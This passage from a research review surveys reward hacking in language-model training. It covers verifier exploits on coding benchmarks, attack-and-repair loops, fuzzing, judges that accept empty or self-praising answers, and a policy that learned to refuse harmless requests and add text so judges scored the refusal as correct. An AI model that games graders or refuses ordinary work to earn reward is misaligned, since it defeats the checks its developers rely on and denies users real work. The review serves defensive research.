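The method lowered attack success in all nine combinations, but a strong model that has read the repaired verifiers' code can still exploit them easily. Opus 5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 72% of Terminal Bench tasks, 87% of SETA tasks and 89% of KernelBench tasks.

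Benign solve rates fell most on SETA, by 8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Terminal Bench, no model lost more than about 3 points during the loop. The June version had lowered honest solvers' solve rate by 11 points on a different selection of Terminal Bench tasks. In one of those tasks, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. The check stopped programs that falsely reported success but also rejected honest solutions that had legitimately changed the calculation.

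On Terminal Bench, most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, which cut Opus 5's verifier-aware success from 96.1% to 76.8%. The next 13 rounds cut it to 63.1%. Its unhinted success was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after fifteen, so the later rounds mainly helped against attackers that could see the verifier's code. The full loop cost an estimated $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some judge and reviewer calls.

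### Why KernelBench results were 0% in June and 81.1% in October

After the June repairs, neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 could hack the KernelBench verifier. Opus 5 succeeded 81.1% of the time in October. The results don't conflict, because only the October attackers could see the verifier's code.

The studies also differ in other ways. Zhong and colleagues tested their verifier on one task, matrix multiplication, and counted an attack only if the reported speedup was at least twelvefold. The October test covered 53 tasks and required a speedup of at least tenfold. But Opus 5 never succeeded without the code in the October test either, which suggests that knowledge of the verifier explains most of the gap.

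A policy's chance of finding an exploit during training probably lies somewhere between the two figures. Like the attackers behind the lower figure, a policy usually can't read the verifier, but it does learn whether each attempt earned a reward. It can make thousands of attempts and adjust to the results, which could reveal some of what the code would show. The June attackers had no such feedback, because they wrote their programs once and the researchers then scored the same programs on every version of the verifier.

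A public benchmark's verifier is also hard to keep secret. Both teams publish or plan to publish their repaired verifiers, and a future model could encounter that code during training or look it up.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Terminal Bench. They also tried a static alternative, which collected up to 15 successful attacks on the unchanged verifier and then repaired it once. The figures are for Opus 5.

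| Version | Unhinted attack | Verifier-aware attack | Benign solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Loop whose attacker can't read the code | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, with validation | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, without validation | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Full loop, without validation | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

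Access to the code made a large difference. Without it, the attacker in the loop soon ran out of new exploits to try, and the unhinted success rate hardly changed after the second round.

In its discussion of the static method, the paper compares the full loop's 63.1% with 72.5%, the result of a single repair without validation. The validated repair, at 83.3%, is a fairer comparison because the full loop also validates its patches. The full loop cost six times as much, so extra computation could explain some of its advantage. The results after two rounds suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. By then the loop had made at most six attacks per task, compared with up to 45 for the static method, and verifier-aware success had already fallen to 76.8%. A new attack on a repaired verifier seems to be more useful than another attack on the original.

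Without validation, most of the 20-point drop in the benign solve rate had occurred by the second round. Which check matters most is less clear. Without the replay of stored solutions, the rate was 87.6%, and with about 300 attempts, the difference from the full loop could be due to chance. The rate was 93.5% without the review and 91.5% without the fresh solver, both slightly above the full loop's rate. The checks may overlap enough that any two catch most bad patches.

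The June study unintentionally tested patch validation on KernelBench. To save money, the team checked each patch with the reference solution instead of a model. The fixer blocked a standard function for loading custom GPU code, even though the example in the task instructions used that function. The reference solution never called it, so every patch passed. The final verifier stopped all attacks but also rejected every honest solution from both models.

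The team then showed the fixer one honest program that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks. The benign solve rate rose to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and no attack succeeded, so the 0% in June depends on this later correction. But the same correction to the fifth-round verifier raised Gemini's unhinted attack success rate from 0% to 61%, so that verifier had looked secure only because it rejected almost everything.

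### Weaker models hardening against stronger ones

A benchmark may have to withstand models that don't exist yet, so it matters whether a weak model can repair a verifier well enough to stop a stronger one. The June loop that stopped both attackers on KernelBench used only Gemini 3 Flash. Without hints, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39.2% to 16.7% on 77 Terminal Bench tasks.

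The weaker model could do this because it had more information. Zhong and colleagues also ran the KernelBench loop with an attacker that couldn't read the code and without sharing patches between tasks. The loop stopped after two rounds because Gemini 3 Flash found nothing more. Opus 4.7 then hacked that verifier 61% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs. When the loop's attacker could read the code, Opus's rate fell to 0% even without shared patches.

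With help from the code, attackers in the loop twice found the exploit that slows the reference program. The stronger Gemini model did not find it in 49 unaided attempts. The fix worked against both kinds of attacker because it removed the flaw itself.

In October's results, when the stronger model had the same information, verifier-aware success at the end of the loop ranged from 40.2% to 81.1%, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of its attacks on SETA. The ablations don't include a loop run by one of the stronger models, so it is unclear how many of the remaining flaws a better attacker would have found.

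### Publicly known exploits

Attackers may also reuse exploits that others have found. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 published exploits for KernelBench and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to adapt each one. Eleven interfered with timing or correctness checks, three relied on statistical regularities in the test problems, and one skipped redundant operations. The search-and-repair loop had no access to descriptions of these exploits. After its repairs, the success rate fell from 62% to 0% for Gemini and from 44% to 0% for Opus 4.7.

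Terminal Bench was harder. The team tested the eight attacks on the grading programs that Zeng and colleagues later reused as hints, and their overall success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The rate fell for every attack, but no single decline is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The June loop made results worse on Terminal Bench when its attacker could not read the verifier. Hinted success rose from 51.6% to 56.2%. After a judge removed attempts that solved the task legitimately, the increase was larger, from 42.9% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs added more grading scripts for these exploits to interfere with, and that the loop had never encountered attacks of this kind.

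Isolation was much more effective against the same eight exploits. In October, Gemini 3.1 Pro received all eight hints in one prompt, and its success rate was 23.2% on the original tasks, 3.3% after isolation and 1.0% after the loop. The June loop could have added isolation as a repair but evidently did not do so reliably. A developer who already knows that the agent can reach the grader should fix that first and use the loop to find flaws nobody has noticed.

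### Sharing patches between tasks

Because the KernelBench tasks share their checking code, Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a shared store of patches. After repairing a task, a fixer could add any change that was not specific to that task, and the fixers for other tasks copied it at the start of their next round. The store accumulated 171 changes from 45 tasks, 13 of which contributed code to the final verifier for matrix multiplication.

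Sharing patches helped most when the attacker in the loop could not read the verifier. In that setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted success on KernelBench was 52% without shared patches and 6% with them. When the attacker could read the verifier, hinted success was already down to 2% without sharing, which left little room for improvement.

On Terminal Bench, where tasks have only some routine test code in common, sharing patches reduced unhinted success from 24.0% to 16.9% but also reduced the benign solve rate from 72.6% to 64.8%. A shared patch can protect the script that starts the tests, but it can't make the verifier of a disk-copying task reject a link to the original. Most of the hacks in the audit exploited task-specific gaps like the latter.

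A shared store can also spread mistakes. In the eleventh round on KernelBench, one fixer narrowed a copied patch because it was blocking legitimate programs. This raised Gemini's benign solve rate from 0% to 94%. Over the next two rounds, the fixer copied the faulty version back from the store, and the rate returned to 0%.

Zeng and colleagues replaced the store with shared notes for KernelBench. Each note describes an exploit and a repair, and the software records whether the repair passed validation, so a fixer can also learn from failed patches. Any repair based on a note has to pass the checks for the new task. This should prevent the problem from June, but they ran ablations only on Terminal Bench, where they did not use the notes.

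### Web and desktop tasks

The method also works outside programming. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack and patch ten benchmarks, including WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on desktop software. Their system, BenchJack, first finds where the verifier relies on anything the agent can influence. It then looks for eight classes of flaw and writes an exploit. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

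A patch nearly always stopped the exploit that had prompted it, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The team continued with those four. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those benchmarks were hackable, and WebArena and OSWorld had no hackable tasks left.

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly exploitable after one patch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' design, in which agent and verifier share an environment, and argue that such benchmarks need a redesign. This agrees with the October finding that repairs work far better after isolation. But a shared environment doesn't explain every case, since poor isolation was also among the main flaws of SWE-bench Pro, one of the four benchmarks that the loop did repair.

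These results are less informative than those on KernelBench or Terminal Bench because the same system guided the repairs and measured their effect. The main results also give only hack rates, so they don't show whether the patched benchmarks still accept all honest work.

Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so checking the final state can't show whether the agent overwrote the file first.

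### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. It takes fewer resources than running an agent loop, and a developer can do it before training begins. Xin's audit of maths checkers was a form of fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied the idea to three domains: maths answers, short programs and tool calls (structured requests to another program, such as one to schedule a meeting).

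For each domain, Ray wrote a verifier with deliberate bugs and a stricter version. A program then altered answers in known ways, such as giving two contradictory results or naming the wrong tool, and both verifiers scored them. Any answer that the buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected pointed to a possible flaw. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

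Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. The table shows how the false-positive rate fell, leaving out checks that made no difference.

| Domain | False-positive rate after each added check |
|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.3% at first; 23.3% with a marked final answer; 0% with strict reading of numbers |
| Tool calls | 87.4% at first; 74.8% with the right tool; 37.4% with the right values; 24.8% with no extra fields; 12.4% with no repeated fields; 0% with no surrounding text |
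| Programs | 55.0% at first; 26.0% when printed text no longer counted as an answer; 0% with hidden tests |

The procedure was the same in all three domains, but the most useful repair differed. For example, requiring a marked final answer does not help catch a tool call that contains the wrong date. The order of the checks also affects how much each one appears to contribute. For programs, the function-name check and the time limit came after the hidden tests, when no errors were left to remove, so they appeared to contribute nothing.

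The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ray's sets of tool calls and programs contained no correct answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well. The bugs were also Ray's own, and the strict verifiers were written to fix those bugs.

A test on existing software is more informative. The Math-Verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which had the right number in the text but not as a properly stated final answer. Whether those count as errors depends on how strictly the developer wants answers to be stated. A checker based on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third tool, which checks the structure of tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong calls because it could not read any of them. A fuzzing report should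 therefore include the number of answers the verifier could read as well as the number it wrongly accepted.

Ray ran a simple learning algorithm that chose among prepared maths answers, rather than training a language model. With the buggy verifier, the algorithm earned an average reward of 0.97, while only 17% of its answers were correct by the strict standard. In a separate test, random search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. The prepared answers included many exploits, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly a real policy would find one. They do support the concern that a learner can find an exploit from rewards alone, without access to the verifier's code.

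Fuzzing works only if the developer knows which of the generated answers are wrong. This is easy for a sum or a tool call, where changing a number or name makes the answer incorrect. The attack-and-repair loop similarly needs someone or something to decide whether a rewarded attempt was a hack and to supply correct solutions to replay. For terminal tasks, a judge can base that decision on the agent's actions and the verifier's output. For medical advice, the judge can use only the reply, and it may have the same weaknesses as the judge under attack.

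## Stronger judges and judges trained on adversarial examples

Because open-ended work depends mostly on judges, developers also try to harden the judge. They can choose a more accurate model, train the judge on answers that fooled it, or have it reason before it gives a verdict. These changes usually reduce errors on fixed sets of answers. The results are less consistent when the judge is used to train another model, partly because even an accurate judge may be applying an incomplete rubric.

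### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of a better judge by changing only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o mini supplied the reward in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. The table compares each training judge with the reference, the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on answers from before training.

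| Training judge | Subject | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, so they can't go into the formula for J, which needs separate rates for correct and wrong work.

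Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise when they trained on medicine with the weak judge.

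A rising share of wrong credits doesn't by itself prove that the policy was exploiting the judge more. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early in training. If the policy later makes fewer real improvements and earns only 21 valid new credits, the same number of errors makes up 65% of the total. The rewards are clearer evidence. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, but under the strong judge the two stayed close together.

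The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same mix. Both gave credit for partly met criteria, for claims that a reply only implied, and for replies on roughly the right topic. Splitting criteria that contain two requirements should therefore help whichever judge a developer uses.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

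gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it), per token

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it didn't indicate when to stop. However, the gap probably can't detect a rubric's omissions, because an answer written to satisfy the rubric will usually share them.

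### What a better judge can't correct

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from before and after the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

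The rubrics probably explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on a claim being true or on something being absent. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria that reward content and one that forbids false claims, all weighted equally. An accurate reply that meets five of the nine scores 6 out of 10. If the policy adds a paragraph that meets three more but contains a false claim, the score rises to 8. The judge has applied every criterion correctly, so a more accurate judge would give the same score.

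Wrong verdicts on the criteria also contributed to the fall in overall quality, and a better judge can correct those. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Removing the rest would probably require changing the rubric, for instance by adding penalties for errors and padding.

This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics and retrain. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel without a rubric may also favour short answers, which would explain part of its preference but not the lower ratings for factual correctness.

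The strong-judge policy's steady improvement on HealthBench shows that it got better at satisfying rubrics it had not trained on, but not that its advice got better. HealthBench also grades by rubric, and 76.1% of its weight rewards responses for including something. The panel's preferences split in the same way there.

Gupta and Joshi review two other experiments on rubric quality. In one, policies trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while those trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0. In the other, reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it much less. A policy can still learn something from an incomplete rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' gain in completeness also suggests.

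### How a policy finds a judge's bias

A natural judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

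A second judge set the bonus to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

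| Rewarded feature | Instruction following: first step of hacking (odds ratio) | HealthBench: first step of hacking (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Blessings | Not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
| Fixed format | 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If it occurs in a fifth of good answers and a third of poor ones, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, and the ratio is 0.5. Policies generally took longer to exploit features with low ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces features that accompany good answers and suppresses those that accompany poor ones, so the policy has fewer chances to discover the bonus for a suppressed feature. They think the two cases without hacking occurred because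 the feature was rare in that kind of answer. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the effect of a trigger word also depended on how often it appeared and how good the accompanying answers were.

Once the policy had found a bias, it exploited the bias faster when the rewarded feature was easier for it to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. On the instruction task, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

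Self-praise, the bias that took longest to find, did the most harm. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words the score was 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings it was 43.2. A bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, below its starting point, and also did the most damage on the instruction task. A developer who tested either of these judges in a 400-step training run would have missed this bias.

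### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges give credit to answers with no content, even when they have the correct answer for comparison. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short generic phrases, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted.

They then tested ten content-free responses on judges from several companies. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted them, averaged over the ten responses. The first two datasets cover general subjects, and the other three cover mathematics.

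| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | The same, with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 10.4% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 20.2% | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 21.5% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 17.5% | 22.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

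The adversarial examples in the last column were easy to make. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained the same base model on the fragments plus the 160,000 ordinary examples used to train the judge in the fourth column. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples.

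The protection held on all five datasets and against all ten unseen responses, but most of it came from the ordinary examples. Training on ordinary examples alone reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the adversarial examples reduced it to 0.1%. Nearly all of the extra benefit was on NaturalReasoning, since the acceptance rate on the other four datasets was already close to zero. The hardened judge did not become too strict, as its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained only on ordinary examples.

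Larger models were not always safer judges, as the first column shows. Asking the judge to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Another fix depended heavily on the task. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. A judge can compare two numbers without seeing the question, but it often needs the question to decide whether two explanations are equivalent.

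### New kinds of attack

The ten test responses were new to the hardened judge, but most of them closely resembled its training examples. A policy or a search program can look for responses that are less similar. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. They also tested the repaired judge during policy training, which Zhao and colleagues had not done. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy in the training runs did not find such strings, but a longer run or a different policy might have.

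*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in reward models. It introduces 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one that imitates it. The pairs cover 13 kinds of flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats, and about two thirds of them concern law, policy and compliance. The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs with a direct edit to the model's weights.

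The edit works because the models they tested calculate the reward as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer and w is a list of weights. The method has three steps:

1. For each targeted kind of flaw, find the training pairs where the model scores the flawed answer higher, and average the difference in h between the flawed and good answers. This gives a direction v.
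2. Calculate Pw, the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions.
3. Replace w with w − αPw.

Moving an answer's representation along v now changes the reward by (1 − α) times as much as before. At α = 1, the movement has no effect on the reward. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for the eight models, so a movement that used to raise the reward now lowers it.

The table shows how often the eight models preferred the good answer, averaged across their published scores. Guessing would give 50% on every row. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety.

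| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted kinds of flaw | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other kinds of flaw | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

In their summary, Liu and colleagues report that editing gained 21.1 points on the targeted flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench, both smaller than the gains these scores show.

Both methods mainly fixed the flaws they targeted and did little for others. The benefit of editing also varied between domains. On RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 29.6% to 46.2% in chat and from 34.8% to 43.3% in code, but only from 49.7% to 52.6% in maths. One model, GRM-Llama-3.2, improved from 32% to 64% in chat but fell from 36% to 29% in maths. A developer who repairs a reward model with legal examples therefore has to test it again before using it for maths.

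### Training an attacker alongside the verifier

A fixed set of adversarial examples goes out of date when the policy finds a new attack. Prover–verifier games address this by training the attacker too. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school maths problems in repeated rounds. In each round, a small verifier first learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover then learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that it accepted. The next round's verifier trained on solutions from both provers.

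The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. However, training requires labels showing which solutions are wrong. An answer key provides these labels in school mathematics, but another judge would have to provide them for medical advice.

The attack-and-repair loops for terminal tasks apply a similar idea to code, but the fixer edits a program instead of training a model. In formal proofs, a sneaky prover gains little from an invalid step because Lean's kernel rejects it. Adversarial training would be more useful for the model that translates problems into formal statements, because most of the wrong acceptances in Chen and colleagues' work on maths problems without answer keys arose in translation.

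### Generative, discriminative and step-by-step verifiers in mathematics

Model-based verifiers for mathematics are mainly generative or discriminative. A generative verifier writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, while a discriminative one directly scores the answer's correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled Huang and colleagues' generative verifiers, fine-tuned or not, in up to 77.9% of cases, but that the discriminative ones stayed robust. During training, a policy began hacking the fine-tuned generative verifier at about step 450 but did not hack a discriminative one.

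One possible reason is that a generative verifier continues a text that includes the policy's answer, so the answer can influence what the verifier writes next. The result may hold only for answers that the verifier can compare with a key. The reward models that Liu and colleagues edited also output a score directly, and each did poorly on at least one kind of flaw.

Process reward models have been easy to exploit, even though they score each step of a solution and so should catch a right answer with faulty reasoning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on such scores alone fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. In another, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions, which means much of the gain had come from wording. A policy also hacked a process reward model that had resisted attacks using its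 gradients.

More accurate verifiers help in mathematics and similar tasks, but not in proportion to their accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, the model-based verifier xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

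### Reasoning judges and the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to hack in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge to score answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then used these judges to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning judges in the last two rows of the table also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

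| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

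Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect. It predicted training results poorly, since the judge with the lowest agreement in the table produced policies with high gold scores. Policies hacked every judge that did not reason, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed the hacking. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse hacking than those that wrote about 200, and on average neither did as well as the judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

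These scores overstate how well reasoning judges solved the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that led the judge to accept the refusal as right. All 100 answers they inspected did this. The strategy worked on the gold judge as well as the training judge, and warning about it in the gold judge's instructions did not help.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to the baseline model 89.6% of the time, which put it just above DeepSeek-R1. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the policies based on Qwen models did not do as well. A later Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing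 and 86.2% on hard prompts with a similar trick.

The likely explanation is that the small judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that found a way to fool a small judge could also fool the gold judge. Policies that hacked judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning got low gold scores, which supports this explanation. Their hacking was just as bad, but the low scores made it easier to detect.

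This also limits what follows from Mahmoud and colleagues' results with a strong judge, because that judge was GPT-OSS-120B too. Their policies showed no growing exploitation, but Liu and colleagues' policies needed 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose sharply. Rubrics may have provided some protection, since a refusal contains few of the facts that earn points on a medical rubric. Without a similar checklist, a developer who relies on a gold judge needs to have people read some of the highest-scoring answers. A handful would have been enough here, because the policy was refusing to write ordinary essays.

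## What training against a hardened verifier does to the model

A hardened verifier scores work more accurately, but a model trained against it may be no better than one trained against the original. The direct test is to train the same model with each verifier and compare the results on new tasks. Zhang did this for short programs and found almost no difference. In the access-control task that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, the model got better or worse depending on the verifier.

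### Weak and strong tests for the same programs

Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One was rewarded for passing the few original tests, and the other for passing the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. Both used the same prompts, settings and five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results, and chose 1.5 percentage points as the largest loss that would still count as small.

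Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests added. On 292 new tasks, with both models scored by the extra tests, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The extra tests corrected an inflated training score but did not make the model noticeably better.

The gap looks less negligible next to the gains from training. With either reward, accuracy rose by less than 3 points on the new MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval+. Zhang's margin of 1.5 points was therefore most of the total gain, and the upper end of the interval is about a third of that gain. The weak tests could still have noticeably reduced how much the model learned.

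The gap is small partly because the extra tests were also sometimes wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% of these programs were definitely wrong (95% interval 36% to 60%). Most of the others failed because of a faulty extra test, an invalid input, a disputed output convention or a time limit.

The wrong programs gave the policy little to learn from. For the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Of the 11 recurring errors Zhang looked at, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those from training. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the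 model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

The weak tests sometimes pushed the model in the wrong direction. In 11.9% of the groups where any program earned a reward, every rewarded program was a false positive. But a bug that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help on the next. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, a trigger word earned the reward on every question, so the policy only had to learn to use that word.

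An average over all tasks could hide damage on the vulnerable ones. On 47 new tasks with weak original tests, the model trained with the extra tests was ahead by 1.6 points. In a second model family, the model trained with them was behind by 1.4 points, so there is no consistent sign of such damage.

Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps. Groups in which only false positives were rewarded did not become more common in either. The result is convincing for one model, but for Llama-3.2-1B the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

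The effect on stronger models is less certain, since none of the models tested had more than 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model would make fewer accidental errors for weak tests to reward, but it would also be better at finding what the tests fail to check.

### Seven ways to weaken an exact verifier

Arunkumar and colleagues weakened an exact verifier in seven ways. They trained Qwen3-4B against each version for 150 steps, then scored the trained models with the exact verifier on 96 questions about new access policies. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

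| Training verifier | Defect | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one access rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | Misreads which features the answer cites | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
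| Random errors, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

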